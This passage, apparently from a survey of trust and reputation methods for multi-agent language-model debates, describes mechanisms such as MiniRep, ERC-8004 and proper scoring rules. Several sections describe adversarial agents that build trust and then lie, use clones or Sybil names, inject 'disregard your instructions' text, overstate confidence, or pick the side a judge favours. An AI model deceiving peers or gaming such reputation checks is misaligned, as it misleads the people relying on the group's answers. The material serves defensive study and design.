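Gemini gained the most from the record when it was reliable and lost the most when it was misleading. After the swap, one of the other peers had the right answer, yet Gemini did no better than when every peer was wrong. It would have scored 90.0% by ignoring all of them. GPT-5 mini gained nothing here over reading its peers without a history, but it kept most of its accuracy in both tests. The test set has only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points and small differences mean little, but Gemini's fall of 62.5 points amounts to 25 questions.

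When all the peers were wrong, giving the agent its own independent answer in stage two raised Gemini's accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0%, DeepSeek's from 45.0% to 65.0% and GPT-5 mini's from 72.5% to 80.0%. All three were still less accurate than they had been alone.

The history records each peer's answers but not which ones were correct. In stage one, the agent therefore has to grade the old answers itself, which requires some knowledge of the subject. Gemini named the right peer 92.5% of the time on the science questions. The small Qwen 3-8B did so only 40.0% of the time even after training, compared with 25% for guessing. So the method may help an agent least on the subjects it knows least about, where it most needs a peer it can trust.

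Five questions are enough to tell a perfect peer from a hopeless one, but real peers differ less. If one agent is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, then after five questions the better agent will lead in 64% of cases, tie in 21% and trail in 14%. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more natural version, with four different models as peers. Qwen 3-4B rose from 42.5% with its peers' answers alone to 70.0% with the two stages, while Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than it did by itself, probably because the strong peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash and added no new information.

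### Whether models use a record unprompted

An agent may know which peer has the better record without acting on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested knowing and acting separately in 13 models. Two sources made conflicting claims. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked in separate requests which source had the better record and which claim the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and measured how many choices changed.

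| Model | Identified the better record | Choices that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

The benchmark does not define a correct choice for these cases, but the beta formula gives the two sources reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 1.39 and 0. With everything else equal, an agent using those weights would always side with the better source, so its choices would all follow the swap, but only GPT-6 Sol's did.

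Prompts can help some models use the records. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the relevant facts in the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Presenting the same facts as a structured list did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.4. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed at or below 0.6 with every version of the prompt. Designers therefore cannot assume that agents will use reliability scores included in their prompts, and it would be safer to apply the weights in the program that counts the votes.

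Models also give weight to sources that deserve none. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt described a predictor that was right 25% of the time on four-option questions and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. Such a prediction has a log-odds weight of zero, yet Gemma and Qwen models shifted substantially towards it. They did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which should have ruled out its answer.

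Other studies suggest that models can judge reliability to some extent but use that judgment poorly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sources correlated with independent ratings at 0.41, but how far the models changed their beliefs correlated with those independent ratings at only 0.089. Bigger and newer models did no better on this second measure. More encouragingly, Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced answers more than professional status did in all three models they tested.

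Even choosing the right peer may not improve the answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, two of which contained evidence for the answer. An algorithm learned from 40 questions which peers were worth consulting, then kept that memory for another 40. Agents consulted peers that held evidence more often with this memory than when starting afresh, by 4.9 percentage points with one model and 4.1 with another. The quality of the final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The algorithm also received feedback based on the correct answer after every revision, which a working system would seldom have.

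### New tasks, new versions and missing outcomes

An agent's record on other kinds of task is some evidence of how reliable it will be on a new kind. One option is to use that record to set the imaginary results in the beta formula. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time overall and has never answered a legal question. Its legal record could start with eight imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, for an estimate of 0.8. If it then gets two of five legal questions right, the estimate falls to 10/15, or 0.67. Using ten imaginary results assumes that skill carries over fairly well between subjects. If agents' scores vary widely from one subject to another, two or three would be more sensible.

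An update to the underlying model can suddenly make an old record misleading. For such changes, Jøsang and Ismail's system includes a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies all the old counts each time a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the record never amounts to more than about ten results. If an update reduces an agent's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score falls halfway to 0.6 after about seven questions on average. An ordinary average over 100 earlier questions would need another 100 to fall that far. But a score based on so few results is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 when reliability is 0.6. If the operator knows when an update happened, it is better to start a new record from that date and carry over part of the old one.

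Chu and colleagues tested a sudden change by moving the evidence to agents that had held none. Memory's effect on the answers was 1.4 points worse after the move than when the roles stayed the same, but the 95% interval ran from −3.5 to +0.7, so the experiment does not show that outdated memory made the answers worse.

If nobody ever learns the right answers, every method here relies instead on agreement between agents, ratings from peers, or a judge's opinion, each of which can reward a shared mistake. The most direct remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the operator already knows, as Abedini and colleagues' preferred defence does. Each agent has to answer about 150 of these to separate one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time by two standard errors. The questions must also resemble the real ones in subject and difficulty, and agents must be unable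 to recognise them, since an agent that recognised them could answer only those honestly.

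## Identity and the manipulation of reputation

An agent's record is useful only while its name and behaviour stay the same, and an adversary can change either. The adversary can also use many names at once, or arrange for other agents to vouch for it.

### Behaving well, then lying

Suppose an agent earns trust by answering 20 questions correctly, then gives three deliberately wrong answers. Its beta score is 21/22, or 0.95, before the first lie and (20 + 1)/(23 + 2) = 0.84 after the third. In a vote with log-odds weights, the agent outweighs seven honest peers with 60% reliability each when it tells its first lie, and would still outweigh four of them if it told a fourth.

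A forgetting factor, which discounts old results, makes the score react faster. With a factor of 0.8, the 20 correct answers count as 4.94. After the third lie, they count as 2.53 and the three lies count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The score is then (2.53 + 1)/(2.53 + 2.44 + 2) = 0.51, and the agent's vote has almost no weight.

The drawback is that the system also discounts honest agents' past results. Even an agent that has never made a mistake cannot score above 6/7, or 0.86, because its record never counts as more than five results. Honest agents also become harder to rank. If one is right 90% of the time and another 70%, the weaker one will have the higher score about one time in seven, however many questions both have answered. If the discount applies even in rounds an agent sits out, an agent that gives 20 correct answers and then skips ten rounds drops to 0.60.

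Discounting also lets the liar regain trust quickly, since nine correct answers are enough to bring its score from 0.51 back above 0.8. A system can slow this recovery by lowering scores faster than it raises them, but no discount rate reduces the influence of the first lie, when the agent still has all the weight it earned. Discounting also fails to expose an agent that lies on one question in ten, chosen for its importance, and answers the rest correctly, because its record looks like that of an honest agent that is right 90% of the time.

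### Discarding a bad name

An agent that got 3 of 10 questions right has a beta score of 0.33, while an unknown agent starts at 0.5. Any agent that scores below 0.5 can therefore raise its score to 0.5 by registering again under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how this possibility harms everyone else. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, and in every round newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

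If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, which sustains almost complete cooperation. This doesn't work when players can freely take new names, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. In theory, everyone could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheats, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation for the whole group.

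Cooperation can survive occasional mistakes if newcomers "pay dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes take advantage of them. Someone who cheats and changes names must start again as a newcomer, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. If a fraction α of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1, or about 0.95 when α is a tenth. Honest newcomers bear this loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

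A debate could require a new agent to answer questions for a trial period before its vote counts. The group would lose the benefit of a good new agent during that period. To deter lying, the trial would also have to burden an agent more than a lie could benefit it, but a language model can answer 20 practice questions with very little compute.

Charging for each name is an alternative, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poorer ones out. They prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, confirms that they have no certificate yet, and signs the new name while it is mathematically disguised. When the applicant removes the disguise, the signature remains valid, but the intermediary does not know which name it signed. People can still take part under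 names without a certificate, though others will have good reason to distrust them.

For language models, such a certificate would have to go to the agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, because anyone can start another copy of a model. The intermediary would then have to decide when two companies count as one operator.

### One party behind many names

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard this is to prevent when no central authority certifies identities. A participant must then either test a new identity directly or rely on identities it already accepts to vouch for it.

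A direct test has to require something that one party could not do under two names at once, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within a time limit. But an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants. The tests also have to run simultaneously, because otherwise one machine can pass them one after another under any number of names.

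Vouching makes the problem worse. If a new name needs five vouchers, five colluding attackers can admit an unlimited number of false names. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can exploit honest vouchers who run their tests at different times, by dividing them into groups of five and presenting a different name to each group. With 100 honest participants, the attacker gets 20 names. Three such attackers would hold 60 of 160 votes, or 37.5%, but a group whose honest agents are right 70% of the time can tolerate only an attacker share below 28.6%.

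Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority, though it may be implicit. A system that identifies machines by their internet addresses, for example, relies on whoever assigns the addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* categorized 90 papers and found no general solution. Resource tests, the most common proposal, seem especially unsuitable for language models. A large AI company has far more computing power than a small developer, and an operator that pays for a model by the query can buy more queries whenever a test requires them.

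Certifying operators would stop one party from posing as many, but it would not stop separate operators from colluding. Colluders can give one another good ratings or submit the same wrong answer. They can also write different arguments for the same wrong conclusion, which makes their agreement look independent. Someone has to examine the answers to catch this.

### How MiniRep uses the current answer

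MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues' reputation system for debates, does examine them. In their example, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle *x*² − 6*x* + *y*² + 2*y* = 9. Completing the square gives (*x* − 3)² + (*y* + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). Seven honest agents give this answer, while three malicious agents with high reputations give (3, 1).

If seven honest agents vote for the right answer and three malicious agents vote for a wrong one, an equal vote picks the right answer, but a vote weighted by reputation might not. Suppose each malicious agent has answered all 20 earlier questions correctly and each honest agent has answered 14 correctly. With log-odds weights from the beta score, the three malicious agents have a combined weight of 9.1 and the seven honest ones have 5.3, so the wrong answer wins.

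MiniRep therefore grades each answer before it counts the votes. The small language model's assessment normally makes up three-quarters of the grade, and agreement with the other answers makes up the rest. The small model also receives information about how many agents gave each answer, so the two parts are not independent.

A separate neural network estimates the risk that an answer is manipulative. It looks for signs such as text that tells readers to disregard their instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. The system then multiplies each agent's historical weight by

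*e* raised to the power 3(*q* − *m*) − 8*r*

where *q* is the answer's grade, *m* is the median grade, and *r* is a risk value based on the current answer and the agent's past behaviour. Suppose the malicious answers in the circle example get a grade of 0.2 and the median is 0.8. Even if *r* is zero, the malicious agents' weights shrink to 17% of their former size. Their total falls from 9.1 to 1.5, and the right answer wins. If the system flags an answer as malicious, the risk value and a further penalty together cut its weight by a factor of more than 100,000.

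Next, MiniRep limits the weight of each clone group. A group of *m* agents that run on the same model can have at most

1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1)

times the weight of its heaviest member. (Here *m* is the number of clones.) Three equal clones therefore count as 1.11 agents instead of three. By the effective-sample-size formula, this is about right for agents with an error correlation of 0.85. The limit grows without bound, and a hundred clones would count as 2.35 agents, but MiniRep also chooses only seven of the ten agents for the final vote and tries to include no more than three from any clone group.

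The system updates its records only after the answer is final. It keeps a long-term average of each agent's grades, a recent average and a log of suspicious behaviour. The recent average falls much faster than it rises. If it stands at 0.9, three answers graded 0.1 lower it to 0.37, and the agent then needs 20 answers graded 0.9 to bring it back to 0.8. A flagged answer also restricts the agent's influence for the next three tasks.

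### What the tests of MiniRep found

Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition mathematics (MATH), emotion labels for short texts (GoEmotions) and programming (HumanEval Pro). They combined four mixtures of strong and weak models with four choices of which agents were malicious and seven attacks, giving 112 conditions per dataset. They compared their method with seven rivals, including an equal vote, the beta system and a version of EigenTrust. The scores below are percentages, and each comparison uses the rival with the best average.

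| Task and measure | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, correct answers | 59.25 (equal vote) | 66.75 | 54.37 (beta) | 61.95 |
| GoEmotions, exact label sets | 21.50 (beta) | 21.75 | 19.59 (beta) | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42 (equal vote) | 34.42 | 34.87 (beta) | 33.94 |
| HumanEval Pro, working programs | 79.50 (equal vote) | 77.75 | 77.92 (EigenTrust) | 78.15 |

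MiniRep did best on mathematics, where it beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions. But much of that advantage has little to do with resisting attacks. MiniRep led the beta system by 11.5 points when all the agents were honest and by 7.6 points when some were not. Under attack, it lost 4.8 points on average, while the beta system lost only 0.9. The simplest explanation is that MiniRep is better at picking out correct mathematical answers, probably because a small model grades them before the vote. The rivals received the same model's grades only after the vote, to update their records. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without the grading model, so they could not isolate its effect.

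When all the agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep averaged 35.7% on mathematics, below the beta system's 36.0%. Its lead on programming was only 0.2 points. On GoEmotions, MiniRep also combined labels by a different rule from its rivals, so those results do not isolate the benefit of its reputation scores.

In one attack, malicious agents built trust by behaving well for 30 tasks, then lied on all 70 that remained. On programming, with a group of mostly strong models, an equal vote scored 45 to 48% against this attack, the beta system 75 to 80%, and MiniRep 81 to 82%. Even an ordinary reputation record helped a lot, but this attacker was easy to catch because it lied on every task after the first 30.

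The detector caught only about 35% of malicious answers on mathematics and about 10% on programming. It could also flag at most three of the ten agents. Exactly three were malicious, but a real operator would not know that number. The agents in these tests never debated. Every method received the same stored answers, so the results show how well MiniRep counts votes but not how well it works against agents that have already persuaded their peers.

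### Knowing which agents share a model

The clone limit depends on knowing which agents run on the same model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when that information is wrong.

An adversary could exploit an error in either direction. If it registers three clones as three different models, they count as three agents instead of 1.11, and MiniRep also treats their agreement as coming from independent sources. The adversary could also falsely claim to run on the same model as two honest agents. With equal weights, this would reduce the honest pair's combined weight from 1.06 to 0.74, because all three agents would share a total weight of 1.11.

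Even honest labels would not always show which agents belong together. Two models from the same developer, or two modified versions of one public model, are neither clones nor independent, but MiniRep has to put them in the same group or in different ones. A useful check on the labels would be to measure how often agents give the same wrong answers to questions with known answers, because this does not depend on what the operators say.

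Zhang and colleagues cite ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the public blockchain Ethereum, as an example of a registry that could supply the labels. But the registration file in the *ERC-8004* specification has no required field for the underlying model. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that neither ERC-8004 nor A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, makes the model part of an agent's signed identity.

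### What an identity scheme has to establish

An agent's record is of little use unless its name establishes at least three things. The first is who operates the agent, because otherwise one party can run many names or abandon one with a bad record. The second is the exact version of the model, because otherwise nobody can identify clones or notice a replacement. The third is continuity, meaning evidence that the operator, model and instructions are still those that earned the record, or a dated list of what has changed.

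A2A covers little of this. It lets agents authenticate themselves, advertise their skills on an "AgentCard", exchange messages and manage tasks. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) sums up A2A's purpose as deciding which agent should handle a task. Authentication can confirm that a message comes from the holder of a particular name, but it doesn't show how many other names the holder has or how the holder has behaved.

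The Agent Network Protocol identifies agents with Decentralized Identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that lets someone prove control of a name without a central registry. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that these identifiers establish identity but not a reputation for good behaviour. Anyone can create more of them, so they do not prevent Sybil attacks by themselves.

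ERC-8004, a draft extension to A2A (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), addresses trust through three public registries: one for identities, one for customers' feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Each agent gets a permanent number, and the blockchain keeps a history of changes to its registration, which provides some continuity. However, the number is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation with it. The registry identifies the owner only by a blockchain address, and one person can create many addresses.

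In one version of the specification, customers could rate an agent only if it had authorised them. Ethereum acknowledges there that Sybil attacks remain possible. A dishonest agent can authorise fake customers, and it might refuse to authorise real ones who seem likely to complain. According to Xiong and colleagues, the version in use instead prevents an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can get around this by using another address.

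Xiong and colleagues collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
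| Rated agents whose displayed reputation those reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The scores would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. One reviewer may rate an agent's uptime and another its success rate, on different scales, and a single extreme rating can move the total. Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feedback registry, as it stands, cannot serve as a signal of trust.

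This market was very young, most of its registered agents were placeholders, and coordinated behaviour does not prove that a group of reviewers has a single owner. Reputations that people paid a lot of money for might attract better defences, but they would also attract better attackers. At these prices, an attacker could outspend the honest reviewers with very little money.

### Stakes and cryptographic proof

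Ethereum's specification treats reputation as one of several sources of trust and recommends stronger protection when more is at risk, as in making a medical diagnosis compared with ordering a pizza. For riskier tasks, it allows for staked money and for cryptographic or hardware evidence about how an agent produced its answer.

A stake is money that someone loses if they misbehave. Unlike reputation, it can make even a new agent's promise credible. If a lie would earn an agent $100 and the system catches one lie in four, the stake must exceed $400 for lying to lose money on average. Stakes also help against Sybil attacks if influence depends on the total amount staked, because spreading the same money over a hundred names then gains nothing. But this gives rich participants more influence, whether or not they are more reliable.

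Someone also has to decide when an agent has misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick object that bonds require a central authority to judge conduct. Under ERC-8004, validators with money at stake run the job again. That works well for a calculation that always gives the same result, but a language model can give two different answers to the same question without any dishonesty, and two runs of the same model can agree because they make the same mistake.

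Cryptographic proof can show which model an agent used. One method lets an operator prove that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, without the checker repeating the computation. Another uses a protected part of a computer's processor, which signs a statement about the program it ran. If the proof identifies the model and covers the answer the agent submitted, either method could reveal that an operator had secretly replaced a model and could confirm which agents are clones.

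Neither method shows that the answer is right. For example, a flawless proof can show that a model answered 18 to the cube question, whether or not 18 is correct. An operator can also instruct a genuine model to argue for a wrong answer, and a proof would expose this only if it covered the instructions and the checker could read them.

The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data. An agent using ERC-8004 to choose a partner for a risky task therefore had only the feedback scores to judge by.

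## Whether an agent reports what it believes

A cryptographic proof can show which model gave an answer, but not whether the agent believes it. Checking this requires evidence of the agent's belief other than the answer itself.

### What could count as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. For a debate, it may be enough to say that a model believes a claim if some lasting internal state leads it to treat the claim as true across different wordings and situations. Researchers look for signs of such a state in the answer a model gives on its own, how consistently it repeats that answer, the probabilities it assigns to its words, and its activations (the numbers its layers compute as it runs).

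Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, ask a model each true/false question twice, once with a user's opinion attached and once without, and count how often the answer changes. A change is good evidence of sycophancy in this test because the user offers little beyond an opinion. In a debate, a peer's message may contain a real reason to change, so a changed answer is harder to interpret. The comparison also fails to detect an agent with standing instructions to mislead, since those instructions still apply when it answers without peers.

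Consistency also does not establish that a model is reporting what it believes. A model that believes something should repeat it when the question is reworded, but so should a model that is lying steadily. Consistency is also poor evidence that the belief is true. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) puts the share of wrong consensus among repeated answers from one model at 42 to 60%. A simulation that ignored differences in difficulty between questions predicted at most 0.6% in three of the four cases and 8.8% in the other.

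Researchers can infer a model's belief from its token probabilities instead of asking it for a number. A model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of one), so if "true" has 70% and "false" 30%, a researcher can take 0.7 as the model's degree of belief. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured beliefs this way across eight models and 73,080 exchanges, and found that the agents violated all three of the assumptions it tested from classical theories of consensus, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs.

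A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next. An agent instructed to answer 18 will give 18 a high probability even if it could work out that the answer is 31.

### What confidence reveals

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token probabilities reveal the quality of an agent's reasoning. A Constructor agent argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and an Auditor agent looked for faults in that argument. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then rated their reasoning on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited the essay. The judge also flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

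The average correlation between confidence and the ratings was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Given one response with a critical failure and one without, the confidence signal would rank them correctly about 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor (AUROCs of 0.804 and 0.634). These figures are probably a little high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each rating.

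Despite the title, the experiment does not test lying. Both agents argued for positions their roles assigned, and nobody measured what they would have said otherwise. The Auditor's probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the other agent's through the middle of its responses, which Keramati and colleagues attribute to the wider choice of things a critic can say. If so, low confidence may only mean that a text was hard to predict, and comparing the raw confidence of debating agents with different roles could be misleading.

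An agent can also state its confidence in words. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested stated confidence and token probabilities in debates between two agents. They first used questions with known answers to adjust each agent's confidence, so that answers given with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. After the debate, the system kept an agent's first answer unless the agent's confidence had risen by more than a set amount. It then added the two agents' log-odds, as in a weighted vote.

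If two agents give the same answer with 0.8 confidence each, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Elahi and colleagues found such figures too high, because agents that have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence. Their correction multiplies the total log-odds by a discount. With a discount of 0.5, the combined confidence is 0.8, the same as for one agent alone.

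The method worked well as a guide to which answers to accept. Over 30 pairs of models and five benchmarks, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single agent or ordinary debate did, with both kinds of confidence. On yes/no reading questions, with confidence taken from token probabilities, it scored 11.0 points higher than a single agent at this, while ordinary debate scored 1.6 points lower.

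This is evidence about correctness, though, and bears on honesty only indirectly. The adjustment would correct an agent that always exaggerates, since its answers at 99% confidence would be right only 70% of the time, but not an agent that exaggerates only on one important question.

### Agents that choose which side to defend

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues measured the debaters' views before the debate began. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its position. Only 145 questions were left, so on more than half, at least one model had no view stable enough to count as a belief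 by this test.

Next, each model chose which side to defend before a judge whose description suggested they would disagree with the model's earlier view. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a judge described as vindictive. Models tended to choose the side the judge would favour over their earlier one. When a debater knows something about its audience, its choice of side is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

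The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective. It found models more persuasive when they defended their earlier views. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, an assumption that oversight by debate depends on. Another explanation is that the judge already shared many of the debaters' views, so arguments for those views would win more often whether or not the debater believed them.

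When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it gave higher ratings to the arguments against the model's earlier view, especially for clarity and relevance. So a judge that rewards well-made arguments may reward the less sincere ones. A debater that picks a side has not claimed to believe it, so the models are not lying in the ordinary sense.

### Private beliefs and public commitments

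Designers of communication languages for software agents faced the problem of hidden beliefs in the 1990s. Under a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an agent could send an "inform" message only if it believed the content and did not think the receiver already had a view on it. Michael Wooldridge objected in 1998 that a standard needs a way to check whether agents comply. Checking compliance with this one would mean working out from a program's code what the program believes, which nobody knew how to do for programs in general.

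Munindar Singh made a related objection the same year. Rules about mental states might work for agents from a single laboratory, but not for agents built by rival companies that would not let others inspect them. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that announces a price of $5 commits itself to that price, whatever it believes, and anyone with a record of the messages can check whether it honours it.

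The objection is stronger for language models, which have no explicit list of beliefs to read. Commitments also have the advantage of needing no theory of what a model is.

Before reading its peers' answers, each agent in a debate could record its own answer, the probability it assigns to that answer, and what would change its mind. For the cube question, an agent might record: "18, with probability 0.7. I will change my answer if a peer gives face numbers that produce a total of 1001 and add up to something else." Anyone could then compare the agent's later behaviour with this record.

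| What the agent does later | Commitment | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to 31 after a peer gives opposite faces adding up to 7, 11 and 13 | Kept | The change has a ground that anyone can check |
| Changes to 1001 because both peers chose it | Broken | The agent gave in without the evidence it had asked for |
| Keeps 18 after a peer gives those numbers | Broken | The agent ignored evidence it had promised to accept |
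| Privately works out 31, but records 18 and keeps it when no peer gives the numbers | Kept | Nothing about the lie |

The last row shows the limitation of checking an agent's public commitments instead of its beliefs. This exposes unexplained changes and broken promises, but an agent can lie from the start and keep every commitment it makes.

If agents run on different companies' computers, one could wait to see the others' answers before recording its own. To prevent this, each agent can first send a cryptographic fingerprint of its answer and reveal the answer only after all the fingerprints have arrived. Recording an answer may also make an agent less likely to change it, since Qian found that a model becomes much more confident in an option once its choice is in the conversation. Storing the first answer outside the conversation might reduce this effect.

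### Scoring a report against the outcome

Unlike a commitment, a scoring rule can give an agent a reason to record what it believes, if the correct answer eventually becomes known. Under the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, an agent that gives a claim probability *r* loses (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false.

Suppose an agent believes a claim with probability 0.7. If it says 0.7, it expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 1, it loses nothing when the claim is true and 1 when it is false, for an expected loss of 0.30. In general, an agent with belief *p* that reports *r* expects to lose

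*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The agent cannot avoid the first term. The second is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only if *r* equals *p*.

A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and many natural rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, an agent that believed the probability was 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

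Even a proper scoring rule penalizes small lies only slightly. An agent that believes 0.7 but reports 0.75 lowers its expected score by 0.0025. The rule also works only on an agent whose behaviour depends on its score, and an adversary with the same belief will still report 1 if it gains more than the 0.09 penalty by doing so.

Influence over the group's answer can be such a gain. If a system weights agents by their stated confidence, an operator that earns more from a larger weight has a reason to make its agent overstate it. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, make agents pay for influence. Each agent submits a prediction and a wager *w*, which becomes its weight in the group's forecast. After the outcome is known, the agent receives

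*w*(*s* − *b* − *cw*)

where *s* is its own score (higher is better), *b* is a baseline that depends only on the other agents' predictions and wagers, and *c* is a positive constant. If the agent expects to beat the baseline by *A*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest at *w* = *A*/(2*c*). An agent with twice the expected advantage should therefore wager twice as much, and one that expects to do worse than the baseline should wager nothing.

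Because the agent's own report cannot change *b*, an honest prediction is best for this payout whatever the other agents do. This holds even after the agent reads their answers and revises its belief, so the design suits debate well. In tests on four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, the wagers performed about as well as weights that a central system had learned.

### Peer prediction

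When nobody knows the answer, an agent's report cannot be scored against it. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that treats the report as a prediction of what a peer will report and scores it against the peer's actual report.

Suppose two agents check a claim that has a 50% chance of being true, and each independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If one agent concludes that the claim is true, the probability that its peer concludes "true" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it concludes that the claim is false, that probability is 0.32. The mechanism is given both figures. When an agent reports "true", the mechanism enters a prediction of 0.68 on its behalf and uses the Brier rule to score the prediction against the peer's report.

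An agent that concludes "true" and says so has an expected loss of 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.22. If it says "false", the mechanism enters 0.32 and the expected loss rises to 0.35. So the agent does best by being honest, provided its peer is honest too. The scheme also requires that both agents start from the same probabilities, that the mechanism has access to these, and that an agent's verdict carries information about its peer's.

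*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for honest grading that failed this last requirement. It scored each grader against a number that was, by construction, independent of what that grader had observed, so a grader that always gave the same grade could do at least as well as an honest one.

Even when every premise holds, outcomes other than honesty can be stable. If both agents always say "true" without checking, each loses (1 − 0.68)², or 0.10, which is less than half of what honest agents lose. Neither gains by switching alone, since saying "false" would raise its loss to 0.46. Economists call such an outcome an uninformative equilibrium. People would normally have to coordinate to reach it, but two copies of a model that says "true" whenever it is unsure can reach it without coordinating.

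### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not need to know the agents' starting probabilities. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. It then earns an information score,

ln(actual share of its answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean over all the agents' predictions. A second score rewards the accuracy of its own prediction.

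Suppose ten agents answer the cube question, six with 1001 and four with 31. The six expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The four noticed that 1001 was tempting and correctly predict a 60% to 40% split. The geometric mean of the predicted shares for 31 is 17.4%, but its actual share is 40%, so each agent that chose it scores ln(0.40/0.174) = 0.83. The mean for 1001 is 76.5%, so each agent that chose it scores ln(0.60/0.765) = −0.24. A penalty for inaccurate predictions lowers the scores of those six by another 0.31 each and leaves the other four unchanged. The scores therefore favor 31, while a majority vote would have returned 1001.

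Honesty should be rewarded because an agent can treat itself as a sample of the group, and so should expect its view to be somewhat more common than agents with other views predict. The answer it believes is therefore the one it should expect to be surprisingly common. This argument assumes a large group of agents that share starting beliefs and reason correctly from their own views to other agents' views.

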